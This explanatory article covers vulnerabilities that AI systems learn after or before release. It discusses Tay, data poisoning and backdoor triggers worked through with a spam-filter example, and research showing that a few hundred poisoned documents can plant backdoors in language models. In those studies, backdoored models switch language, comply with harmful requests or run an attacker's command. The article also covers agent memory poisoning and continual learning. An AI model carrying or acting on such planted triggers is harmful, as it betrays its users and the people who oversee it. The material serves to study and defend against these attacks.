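# Vulnerabilities that AI systems acquire by learning after release

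## What is a learned vulnerability?

A learned vulnerability is a weakness in what an AI system has learned rather than in its program code. Most AI systems get their behaviour from examples, and many keep taking in new examples, corrections or saved notes after release. Anyone who supplies some of that material can influence what the system does, sometimes without breaking into anything or finding a programming mistake. Security researchers have studied the problem since the mid-2000s, at first in spam filters and software that monitors networks for intruders, and later in image recognition, chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using other software).

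The best-known example, though a contested one, is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. Tay wrote in the voice of a 19-year-old American and, as CNN (2016) described it, picked up new language from the people who talked to it. Within hours it was posting messages that praised Hitler and abused feminists. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a teaching case from the University of Texas, reports that Microsoft deleted the worst messages, found that this was not enough, and took Tay offline less than sixteen hours after launch. Peter Lee, the Microsoft vice-president who apologised, wrote that before launch his staff had put in filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions.

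The usual account is that hostile users taught Tay to be racist. According to *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American research non-profit MITRE, Tay used its conversations as training data, a coordinated group filled those conversations with racist language, and Tay then began using such language with users who had done nothing to provoke it. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* gave much the same explanation in the week of the incident.

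In a rival account, learning played almost no part in Tay's behavior. Tay had a function that made it repeat whatever a user typed after the words "repeat after me". Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), from threads on the message board 4chan where users were egging each other on. The first thread opened at 11:00. For nearly six hours its members provoked Tay more or less at random, which amused them but had no lasting effect. At about 16:50 one user discovered the repeat function, and five minutes later another told the board how it worked. Thomas at first wrote that the repeated phrases had entered Tay's language system and come back in later conversations, which would make this a case of learning. He withdrew the claim after searching for examples of Tay reusing the planted text and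 finding none. He concluded that developers had left in a hand-written rule from an open-source chatbot library, and that ordinary quality checks should have caught it. Davi Ottenheimer, whose own search found evidence that users were exploiting the function, quotes that conclusion with approval in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*.

The remaining evidence for the learning account is a handful of odd replies. The Verge's report, archived in the AI Incident Database, traced many of the nastiest of Tay's roughly 96,000 tweets to users whose words it had copied, but noted that some of the weirder ones came unprompted. For example, when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum's 2019 history, also in the AI Incident Database, treats this reply as a sign that Tay had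 internalised what the trolls taught it. Thomas considered it the sort of garble that a language program can produce from any large body of text, whether or not trolls contributed to it.

In principle, one could test whether Tay learned its answer to the Gervais question by putting the same question to the version Microsoft released that morning and comparing the answers. Thomas could not do this because, as he acknowledged, he had no access to the code. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* called it unclear how much Tay had "learned" from the abuse, and that still seems right. There is fairly good evidence that many of the worst messages came from the repeat function, which would have worked just as well in Tay's first minute online. The evidence that Tay learned to produce the others is thin, so Tay is a weaker example of a learned vulnerability than its fame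 suggests.

Thomas's post contains a clearer case, though only as an anecdote. A developer wrote on the forum Hacker News that a home-made chatbot had gone "casually racist" a day or two after activation. The developer traced this through the logs to one particularly vitriolic person, then left the bot running to see whether it would recover. Some months later it was much improved but still occasionally produced a racist remark. The bot was learning from whoever talked to it, as its developer intended.

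### Models, weights and updates

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input into an output: an email into "spam" or "not spam", a question into an answer. In most present-day systems the model is a long calculation that uses a very large set of numbers, the weights, and the values of those numbers determine what comes out. Nobody types the weights in. Training sets them: a program compares the model's outputs with examples, adjusts the numbers slightly so as to reduce the error, and repeats this a great many times. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write down the goal for the simplest kind of training, which amounts to this:

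choose the f in F that minimises Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Each xᵢ is an example input, such as an email, and yᵢ is its label, such as "spam". The loss ℓ is a penalty for a wrong output. F is the set of functions the model could become, and training searches for the one with the smallest total penalty. An engineer can check the training program like any other code, but can't check the examples the same way, because the formula has no term for who supplied them or why.

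Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, as when a bank trains a general language model on its own customer correspondence. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights that a developer can test, release or go back to. An update is any change to a system's weights or stored memory after its release, meaning after someone puts it into use. The definition includes memory because many AI agents save text or records from one task and read them in later ones, so something an agent stores on Monday can change its behavior on Tuesday even if its weights stay the same. Retraining on new data is an older way to change a system's behavior after release.

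### Bugs and learned flaws

A learned vulnerability is a flaw that an AI system learns from material chosen by someone other than the programmer, while its code works as written. A software bug, by contrast, is code that departs from its specification because the programmer made a mistake. An engineer can in principle correct the faulty line and send the correction to every customer.

A spam filter that learns from its users might treat a message as harmless if enough of them move it out of the junk folder. A spammer who controls a thousand accounts and does this with his own advertisements will eventually train the filter to let them through, even though the program's code contains no mistake. Even a perfectly written replacement would have the same flaw if the company trained it on the same records or copied the old weights into it.

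Letting strangers train a filter is arguably a design mistake, and so a kind of bug. Microsoft spoke of an oversight in its preparations for Tay. But such a mistake only gives the attacker an opportunity; which messages get through afterwards depends on what the filter learned, and nobody can find that out by reading the source code.

Vulnerabilities can also lie outside the model's weights. In *AI Insecurity* (2023), Hyrum Anderson, an engineer at the security company Robust Intelligence, contrasts academic research, which places vulnerabilities in the weights, with practical security, which has to search the whole stack of software, training data and model. Tay may be an example. People cited it for years as the classic case of corrupted learning, but if Thomas and Ottenheimer are right, a leftover rule in the software caused its failure.

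### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means changing a system's behaviour by supplying some of the material it learns from. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, separates data poisoning, where the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model and its weights. The cruder attacks make a system perform worse overall. According to NIST, the first known attack of this kind was in 2006, on a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. In another early attack, researchers trained a spam filter on emails labelled as spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject legitimate messages. This damage usually shows up in ordinary performance figures.

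A backdoor is harder to notice because it is learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular cue, the trigger, appears in the input. NIST identifies BadNets, from 2017, as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Its inventors added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and afterwards assigned any image with the patch to it. Other researchers poisoned face recognition systems using physical objects, such as sunglasses and earrings, as triggers. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* also describes two stages, in which the attacker embeds a vulnerability that may be hard to detect and data containing the trigger later activates it. The attacker therefore needs some control over both the training data and the finished system's input. According to NIST, no other attack in the literature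 requires both.

An attack that only crafts an input for a fixed model does not create a learned vulnerability. When the target is a classifier, this is called evasion. NIST gives the example of markings on a stop sign that make an autonomous vehicle misread it as a speed limit sign. The vehicle learns nothing from the encounter. Cleaning the sign stops the misreading, but the underlying weakness was there before the attack and remains afterward. Jailbreaks, which are messages that get a chatbot to disregard its safety rules, normally belong in this category too, because the conversation does not change the model's weights.

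An input becomes poisoning when the system retains some of it and learns from it. In *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, MITRE describes attackers who persistently change an agent's behaviour by getting it to add instructions or preferences to its own memory. MITRE also includes manipulation of a single conversation, where earlier messages influence later answers. Text that disappears with the conversation leaves the released system unchanged, whereas an entry in stored memory updates the system and can affect people who never saw the original message.

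### Attacks that teach and attacks that probe

The distinction between corrupting a learner's training and exploiting a learner that is already trained comes from 2006 work by Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. Their running example is an intrusion detection system, software that sorts network traffic into "normal" and "intrusion". A causative attack alters the training process through influence over the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and uses probing, or analysis done elsewhere, to discover information about the learner, such as which intrusions it fails to recognise.

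They classify attacks in two further ways. An attack may be targeted, meant to get one particular intrusion accepted, or indiscriminate, where any intrusion will do, though they treat this as a spectrum. It may also violate integrity, so that hostile traffic passes as normal, or availability, so that the system wrongly accepts and rejects so much traffic that it becomes effectively unusable. Availability attacks are easy to underrate. Someone who teaches a detector to reject many legitimate web connections may well induce the administrator to switch it off, even though no intrusion has yet got past it.

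The scheme has remained in use. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a later paper on a standard type of classifier, introduces poisoning using the same split between causative and exploratory attacks. Anderson applies the scheme to Tay, which he labels an "indiscriminate causative integrity violation of online learner". The label fits if Tay's conversations changed what Tay had learned. Someone who only uses a repeat command has caused no learning, however offensive the result.

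The term "online learner" also comes from the 2006 paper. It means a system that trains continuously, rather than in a phase that ends, and doesn't refer to the internet. Barreno and colleagues recognised that this flexibility creates a risk. Because an online learner's behaviour changes over time, an adversary has an opportunity to influence how it changes, and a slow attack may be hard to detect.

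### When the flaw arrives

NIST still places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage. This works for a model that its developer trains once and then leaves alone. It fits badly when a system is in daily use and its operators retrain it every week, because the training stage never ends. A lot of confusion about whether learned flaws come "before" or "after" deployment seems to start here, since there are three possibilities rather than two.

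A model may learn the flaw before release. A classifier with a BadNets-style backdoor already has the flaw when it ships, so a customer who never updates it still has the backdoor. The only new event after release is that someone gives the classifier an input containing the trigger.

A system may also acquire the flaw after release. NIST describes detectors that look for cyberattacks on industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the plant's daily operation because its normal readings drift over time. An attacker who can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so that a real attack goes undetected. The detector did not have this weakness when the vendor released it. An agent likewise acquires a flaw after release when an attacker alters its memory.

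There is also a mixed case, in which an attacker prepares the flaw before release and later learning activates it. For example, a supplier might publish a model that behaves well on every input, including any secret cue, until a customer's routine fine-tuning switches on the bad behaviour. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, which is triggered by an input, this flaw stays dormant until someone updates the model, and that person may be innocent.

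Only some learned vulnerabilities, such as the industrial detector's, therefore arise entirely after deployment. Many backdoors, including those that made the subject famous, were complete by the end of the original training. The cause of a dormant flaw also exists before release, but the harmful behaviour appears only afterwards. A sufficiently thorough examination before release could, at least in principle, expose a complete backdoor, but it could not find a weakness that does not exist yet. To find a dormant flaw, a tester would have to try the updates that customers might later make, as well as the inputs they might send.

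## Why can a system with no bug in its code be taught to fail?

Training determines what a system does on inputs that resemble its training examples. Most models could still do almost anything on other inputs, and an attacker can exploit this by supplying a few examples. A spam filter with two features is enough to show how.

### A filter with two features

Suppose the filter records two things about each message. The feature x1 sums up the wording, and is +1 for spam and −1 for ordinary mail. The feature x2 is 1 if the message contains a certain mark, such as an invisible character, and 0 if it doesn't. No normal message contains the mark, whether it is spam or not, so in normal mail x2 is always 0. The filter multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

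spam if w1·x1 + w2·x2 is above 0, not spam if it is below 0

Training has to find the two weights. On normal mail this is easy, because any positive w1 will do and w2 makes no difference. Now an attacker adds some messages that are plainly spam, contain the mark and have the label "not spam". The rule sign(x1 − 2·x2), with w1 = 1 and w2 = −2, fits all of the examples:

| Message | x1 | x2 | Label in the training data | x1 − 2·x2 | Filter's output |
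|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal spam | +1 | 0 | spam | +1 | spam |
| Ordinary mail | −1 | 0 | not spam | −1 | not spam |
| Marked spam | +1 | 1 | not spam | −1 | not spam |

This filter makes no errors on normal mail and lets every piece of marked spam through. The training program has met its specification, which was to find a rule with as few errors as possible on the examples.

The perceptron, one of the oldest training procedures, arrives at exactly these weights. It goes through the examples one by one, and whenever the filter gets one wrong (a score of zero counts as wrong), it adds the message's features to the weights if the label is "spam" and subtracts them if it is "not spam". A filter that has already learned from normal mail starts with w1 = 1 and w2 = 0. Marked spam scores 1, which is wrong because its label is "not spam", and the correction changes the weights to 0 and −1.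 Normal spam then scores 0, also wrong, and the weights become 1 and −1. Another round of the same two corrections gives 1 and −2, and after that the filter gets every example right. Only marked spam can change w2, because each correction to w2 is a multiple of x2, which is 0 in all normal mail.

The developer now tests the filter on a million fresh messages. Each has x2 = 0, so its score is w1·x1 + w2·0 = w1·x1, which doesn't depend on w2. A clean filter with w2 = 0 and the attacked one with w2 = −2 therefore give the same answer on every message, and testing more messages like these would not distinguish them. A tester would have to try messages that contain the mark, either by knowing about it or by chance. With a filter this small, the developer could also inspect the weights and ask why a feature that never occurs has a weight of −2. That isn't an option for a language model with billions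 of weights, few of which have any meaning that a person could read off.

The attack works only because the filter can detect the mark. Without x2, normal spam and marked spam are the same input, x1 = +1, with contradictory labels, so no rule fits both. The rule with the fewest errors then uses the more common label. With 1,000 normal spam messages and 10 from the attacker, that rule labels them all spam and the attack fails. An attacker who supplied more than 1,000 could reverse this, but the filter would then let all spam through, and somebody would notice.

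### Room for false exceptions

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned this sort of example into a general theory. They too begin with a spam filter and a watermark. They use the term "patch function" for a change, such as adding the watermark, that doesn't change an input's correct label. Spam with an invisible character in it, for example, is still spam. The attacker chooses a patch, a target label and a number m, takes m random examples of the other class, patches them and adds them to the training data under the target label. The learner then picks a rule with the smallest training error, which is formally called empirical risk minimisation.

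Manoj and Blum count an attack as successful only if it meets two conditions. First, some rule must fit all the clean and poisoned examples without error. Second, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule the learner picks must give the target label to at least a share 1 − ε of patched inputs, however many clean examples the learner has. With enough clean examples, the rule will also be accurate on normal inputs, so its ordinary test results will look fine.

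Whether such an attack exists depends on a quantity called memorization capacity. Let h* be the true rule, and take k groups of inputs that don't overlap. The learner's set of possible rules can memorize these groups if, for every way of assigning the two labels to the groups, it contains a rule that gives each group its assigned label and still agrees with h* on normal data with probability 1. The memorization capacity is the largest k for which this is possible. Roughly, it counts the false exceptions a learner could add to the true rule without affecting its performance on normal data.

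In the two-feature filter the capacity is exactly 1. Marked spam is one such group, since the filter classifies it as spam when w2 = 0 and as not spam when w2 = −2, and classifies normal mail the same way with either weight. The only other input that never occurs normally is ordinary mail with the mark. A capacity of 2 would require, among other things, weights that pass marked spam and block marked ordinary mail. Then w2 would have to be both below −w1 and above w1, which is impossible when w1 is positive. Without x2 the capacity is 0, because every possible input occurs in normal mail.

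Manoj and Blum prove that a capacity of at least 1 is sufficient for a backdoor and that a capacity of 0 rules one out, provided one counts only the groups that the attacker's permitted patches can produce. With a capacity of k, an attacker can install k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger. The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success has the form

m ≥ C · (1/ε) · (VC(H) + log(1/δ))

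where C is a constant and VC(H), the VC dimension, is a standard measure of how flexible the learner's set of rules is: the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. The size of the clean data set does not occur in the formula.

Spare capacity is common. If a linear filter (one that adds up weighted features) has d features but normal data vary in only s independent directions, the capacity is at least d − s. If d is large enough compared with s, a direction chosen at random will usually serve as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the normal data look like. The capacity can be above zero even when normal data cover every possible input. One of Manoj and Blum's examples is a rule on the numbers between 0 and 1 that switches label s times, while the learner allows up to d switches. The extra switches leave room for at least (d − s)/2 exceptions, rounded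 down. The capacity is zero in some cases, such as certain linear rules whose normal data fill a convex region in every direction. A less flexible model would therefore help in principle. But Manoj and Blum also cite evidence that models have to memorise rare, atypical examples to do well on new ones, and a model that can do this probably has room for an attacker's examples as well.

All this assumes that there are two labels, neither rarer than about one in fifty, and that some rule is right about every input and the learner can find it. It also assumes that the learner minimises training error and uses no other knowledge. This last assumption matters because Manoj and Blum show that if the trigger is small compared with the gap between the two classes, a learner required to keep a wide gap cannot fit a sufficiently contaminated data set without some loss, which reveals the attack.

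Language models violate most of these assumptions. A sentence has many acceptable continuations, so there is no perfect rule to add exceptions to, and training never gets close to zero error. The model often sees each document only once, and what it retains depends on the order of the documents and the step sizes used in training. Its developers then train it further on quite different material. The VC dimension also grows with the size of the model, so the formula for m, taken literally, means that the attacker needs more examples for the guarantee to hold on a larger model. Fewer may well do, since m is only a sufficient number, but the theory gives no reason to expect a few hundred to be enough for a model with billions of weights. The theory explains why extra clean data may not help, but it doesn't settle how model size affects the attack.

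### Why the number can matter more than the share

Researchers have usually described an attack by its poisoning rate, the share of the training examples that the attacker supplied. This is the right measure when bad examples compete with good ones over the same inputs, as in the filter without x2, where the attacker needed a majority. With x2 they don't compete, because only marked messages affect w2. A single marked message among a million is therefore enough if the learner fits every example. Manoj and Blum likewise note that, in their theorem, the poisoned fraction can shrink towards zero as long as the number of poisoned examples is large enough.

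Good and bad text do compete in language models when the damage is general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the text used for pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, without using a trigger. They then measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality grew approximately as C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the text and the exponent a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. Someone who only wants to make a model worse has to outweigh good text with bad, which gets harder as the data set grows.

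Triggers in real data lie in between, because hardly any feature is as unused as x2. Every pixel in a photograph varies a little, so normal photographs partly constrain the weights that a trigger needs. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simple type of classifier, that a trigger of a given strength does the most damage in the direction in which normal data vary least, and x2 is the extreme case. The paper reports the same pattern in an image-recognition network with 5% of its examples poisoned.

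They also found that a stronger trigger in the training data can weaken the attack. In the filter, for example, if the mark had a strength of 10 in the attacker's messages, a weight of −0.2 would be enough to fit them, because 1 − 0.2·10 = −1. A learner that keeps its weights small would stop at that weight. Spam with a mark of strength 1 would then score 0.8, and the filter would block it.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives exactly, for a very small model, how much stronger an attacker's trigger must be when a smaller share of the training data is poisoned. Here π is the poisoned share, and α is the trigger strength needed for a given attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. If the model's features are fixed, α grows as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten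 times as strong. If the model also learns which features to use, α grows only as π^(−1/4), and the trigger must be about 3.2 times as strong. Learning features makes modern networks good at their work, but here it also makes them easier to attack. The drop in normal accuracy is proportional to π², so at a poisoned share of one in a thousand it is of the order of one in a million, which no routine test would detect.

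Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism consistent with experiments in which a fixed number of bad documents was enough, but it fits those experiments only loosely. Their mathematics assumes unlimited data, so it can describe the share of bad examples but not their number. Even in their analysis, a trigger of fixed strength loses its effect as that share goes to zero. They have shown that using only a small share of bad examples weakens an attack less than older theories implied.

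### The 250-document experiment

The experiments come from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration that included the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). Half of the models got about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the largest of these got over twenty times as much text as the smallest. The other 36, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, got either half or double that amount per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

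Souly and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant. They measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and considered a rise of 50 after the trigger to be visible damage. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size finished with a rise of more than 200, while with 100 documents the attack failed. The backdoor from 250 documents was about as strong in the largest model as in the smallest, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, compared with about 0.0035% of the smallest's.

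The same held for other behaviours and for fine-tuning. The researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. With each of three data sets, of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and again the amount of clean data made little difference. Alina Oprea, a co-author of the NIST taxonomy, had said in January 2024 that controlling a few dozen training samples could be enough, which looks about right for fine-tuning.

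The figure of 250 does not hold for every training setup. When Souly and colleagues varied the size of the adjustments made to GPT-3.5 Turbo during fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90, with the data set held at 1,000 examples. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment, made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned material. In the perceptron, likewise, w2 had to move twice, no matter how much normal mail came in between.

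Souly and colleagues list several limits to their study. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest commercial models have. They tested only simple behaviours and leave open whether complicated ones need more data. They also did not demonstrate an attack that survives every stage of development into a finished product. In follow-up tests, later training on suitable clean examples removed much or nearly all of the German-switching backdoor.

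A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of making an AI agent run an attacker's command on its user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining text, so the attack had to survive clean post-training, the later rounds of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant or agent. They counted an attack on a given request as successful if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and a trigger that can occur in a user's ordinary request, the success rate was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion. The agents almost never ran the command on requests without the trigger.

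So the harmful behaviour can survive, and within this small range larger models were more vulnerable. But teaching it took far more poison than teaching the gibberish did. Using a rarer kind of trigger, Hu and colleagues reduced the poison for the largest model from 0.1% of the text to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, and the success rate fell from 20% to 1.4%. Those 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, yet the attack nearly always failed, even with 32 attempts per request. These were single training runs, and every model read the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the text fell together, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

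Better evidence comes from fine-tuned agents. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs and again found that the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, determined whether a backdoor took hold, although none did with fewer than 750. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that extra clean data can even strengthen the poison in some settings. A company that hopes to dilute bad examples with good ones is therefore relying on something that has repeatedly failed in experiments. The number of bad examples an attacker needs seems to depend mostly on the behaviour being taught and on how the model trains, and nobody can yet predict it.

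### Is this a new kind of flaw?

A security engineer might find this mistake familiar. Somebody decided to let the filter learn from strangers. Learning is a privileged operation because it changes the part of the system that decides which mail gets through, and the filter performs it on input that nobody has checked. A website makes the same mistake when it pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command, and the remedy is to check the text and restrict what it can reach. On this view, the flaw is that the filter accepts unchecked input to learn from, and the weight on x2 is the resulting damage.

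The objection has merit, because if only the company's own staff could label mail, the attacker's messages would never have entered the training data as "not spam". It also rightly places responsibility on the people who designed the intake, and it points to things they can do straight away. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, at least for someone who already has access. An organisation that has left its training data on an open server should therefore probably fix that before worrying about triggers.

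Poisoned training examples are harder to check for than malicious database commands. Database commands have a precise grammar, so a program can treat a visitor's text as plain text and never as a command. No such grammar distinguishes a poisoned example, which can be a well-formed record with the wrong label. Wrong labels are common anyway, because people disagree about what counts as spam and click the wrong button. Whether an example does harm depends on the other examples and on what the model learns from all of them together. Manoj and Blum prove, under further assumptions, that picking out the bad examples is about as hard as learning a rule that no trigger can fool. An engineer can also take away a web form's right to issue database commands without breaking the form, but a model learns nothing from an example that can't influence its weights.

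People have debated for some time how closely AI vulnerabilities resemble those in ordinary software. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports on an expert workshop that CSET held with Stanford on this question in July 2022. Elsewhere, CSET briefly makes the case that they differ because data, rather than a programmer's logic, shape AI models, which often makes their vulnerabilities harder to identify precisely.

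In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) examined each component of generative AI systems, from the training data to the user interfaces, and identified 31 classes of vulnerability. They consider most of these fundamentally different from traditional software flaws, because the vulnerabilities often arise from statistical learning, the make-up of the data and trade-offs in training rather than from errors in code. They judged weaknesses connected with training data to be the greatest overall risk. Because many of the vulnerabilities can be only partially patched, they recommend treating some as structural risks that an organisation has to contain by other means, such as monitoring the system and limiting what it may do.

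The number 31 matters little in this dispute, since other researchers could sort the same weaknesses into twenty classes or fifty. Some of the classes concern text that users enter while the model stays unchanged, so they aren't learned vulnerabilities. Alhajjar and colleagues also concede an important point to the sceptic when they compare the persistence of these weaknesses to that of certain architectural weaknesses in traditional computing, which can also outlast one version after another. Other systems can therefore be hard to patch too, but AI seems to differ in the reason, which is that there is often no discrete mistake to correct.

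*Mind the Gap* (2024), which is about how people report and disclose flaws, says that applying existing methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". As a general claim, that would be far too strong. Restricting who may label training mail is a traditional security measure, and it works in the filter example.

Models that nobody attacked provide better evidence against the intake view. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues downloaded 54 normally trained models from trusted sources and searched them for triggers. A trigger counted only if the model was accurate on normal inputs, the same trigger worked on most inputs of the class under attack, and a person could still classify the altered input correctly. They found 315 such triggers, with at least one in every model. In a widely used image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the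 model assign about 94% of 50,000 test images to the class the researchers had picked. For comparison, a backdoor deliberately planted in another model needed a patch about five times as large. One everyday noun made a model that rates film reviews get the rating wrong for 90% of the test reviews.

The two-feature filter shows one way this could happen. Training often starts from random weights. If w2 starts at −2, training on normal mail will never correct it, and the finished filter lets marked spam through even though nobody labelled a marked message. This is only an illustration. Tao and colleagues attribute the triggers they found mainly to the composition of the data sets, and to a lesser extent to the design of the models and how they were trained.

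Using these triggers can fairly be classed as evasion, since the attacker changes nothing in the model and has to search it for an existing weakness. But the model learned that weakness from data that no outsider had tampered with, so better control over who may contribute would not have prevented it. Tao and colleagues compare this with ordinary software, where attackers plant some vulnerabilities and developers introduce others by mistake. They suggest that developers add a hardening step to training, much as software makers now routinely build in protection against well-known kinds of memory error.

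The intake view is mostly right about how attackers get in and what to do about it first, but it is much less convincing about repair. Suppose the spam-filter company finds out that strangers can label its training mail, and closes the hole within the hour. For the website with the database fault, closing the hole would complete the repair, apart from restoring any records the intruder had changed. But the filter's w2 is still −2, and by the perceptron's rule it will stay there however much normal mail the filter learns from afterwards. The company can retrain without the attacker's messages, if it can tell which ones they were, or go back to an earlier checkpoint, if it knows when they began to arrive.

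## How do AI systems go on learning after release?

The two-feature spam filter learns only from the labels that users put on their mail, but a current AI product may learn in several ways at once. For example, a company might retrain its chatbot on old conversations while the chatbot keeps notes about each user and searches a folder of documents that employees edit every day.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe all of this with one expression. A system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution

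p(· | z, x)

where z is the system's internal state, which can include its weights, its stored memories and the conversation so far. In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question has the same range of answers for every user on every day. In a system that learns, z depends on what has happened to it.

The table compares seven ways a released system can change. It leaves out what a chatbot picks up in a single conversation, which disappears from z when the session ends.

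| Route | What changes | Who can influence it | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining on conversations and ratings | Weights of the next version | Users whose data the company uses, and its reviewers | Often into later versions | Everyone who uses the new version | Restore an older version, or retrain without the data |
| Frequent reinforcement learning from live use | Weights, every few hours | Users whose reactions count as reward | Into later checkpoints, which build on it | Everyone on the new checkpoint | Restore an earlier checkpoint |
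| Fine-tuning by a customer | Weights of the customer's copy | The customer, and whoever wrote its data | As long as that copy is in use | That customer's staff or users | Return to the original model |
| Federated learning | Weights of a shared model | Anyone who controls a participating device | Into later rounds of training | Every device that receives the model | Restore an earlier shared model |
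| Agent memory | Saved text or records | The user, and authors of pages or emails the agent reads | Until someone deletes or replaces it | Usually one user, or a team that shares the memory | Delete the entry |
| Document store | Documents and the search index | Anyone who can add or edit a document | As long as the document stays | Everyone whose questions bring it up | Delete the document and update the index |
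| Tools and workflows that an agent writes | Saved code or instructions | As for agent memory | Until someone removes or rewrites them | One user, or everyone who shares them | Delete or correct the file |

### Retraining, fine-tuning and federated learning

Periodic retraining is the slowest route. A company collects conversations for weeks or months, trains a new version partly on them, tests it and releases it. The people whose conversations it collected notice nothing at the time. A thumbs up or down labels an answer as good or bad, much as the junk button labels email for the spam filter. Employees and contractors teach the model too. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later answers.

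Customers who fine-tune a model get a separate copy, so a flaw in one customer's copy doesn't spread to another's. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count this fine-tuning as continual learning because it is a single deliberate act rather than a process that runs by itself. Fine-tuning still matters for security because the customer usually didn't write all of the data. For example, a firm that fine-tunes a support assistant on past complaints is training it on text written by the people who complained.

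Federated learning trains one model across many devices without collecting their data. Google has used it to improve word predictions on phone keyboards. The server sends the current weights to a group of phones. Each phone trains its copy on what its owner has typed and returns only the resulting change in the weights, and the server averages the changes:

new weights = old weights + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

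Here Δₖ is the change from phone k, nₖ is the number of examples on that phone and n is the total for the group. Keeping the examples on the phone is good for privacy but makes security harder, because the company can't inspect them. Someone who controls a phone can also send back any Δₖ, whether or not it came from real typing.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has published the most detailed account of frequent learning from live use. One of its models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. On 12 September 2025, Cursor released a version of Tab that had learned from programmers' reactions to its suggestions, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

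The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, a program assigns each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

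0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%, so training pushes the model to show nothing when the chance is lower. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion, among other things. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

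Tab learns from its users without asking them questions, and the feedback it gets can be crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same idea, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer hasn't pressed the Tab key within ten seconds. The model therefore receives a small negative signal even if the programmer has only stepped away from the keyboard.

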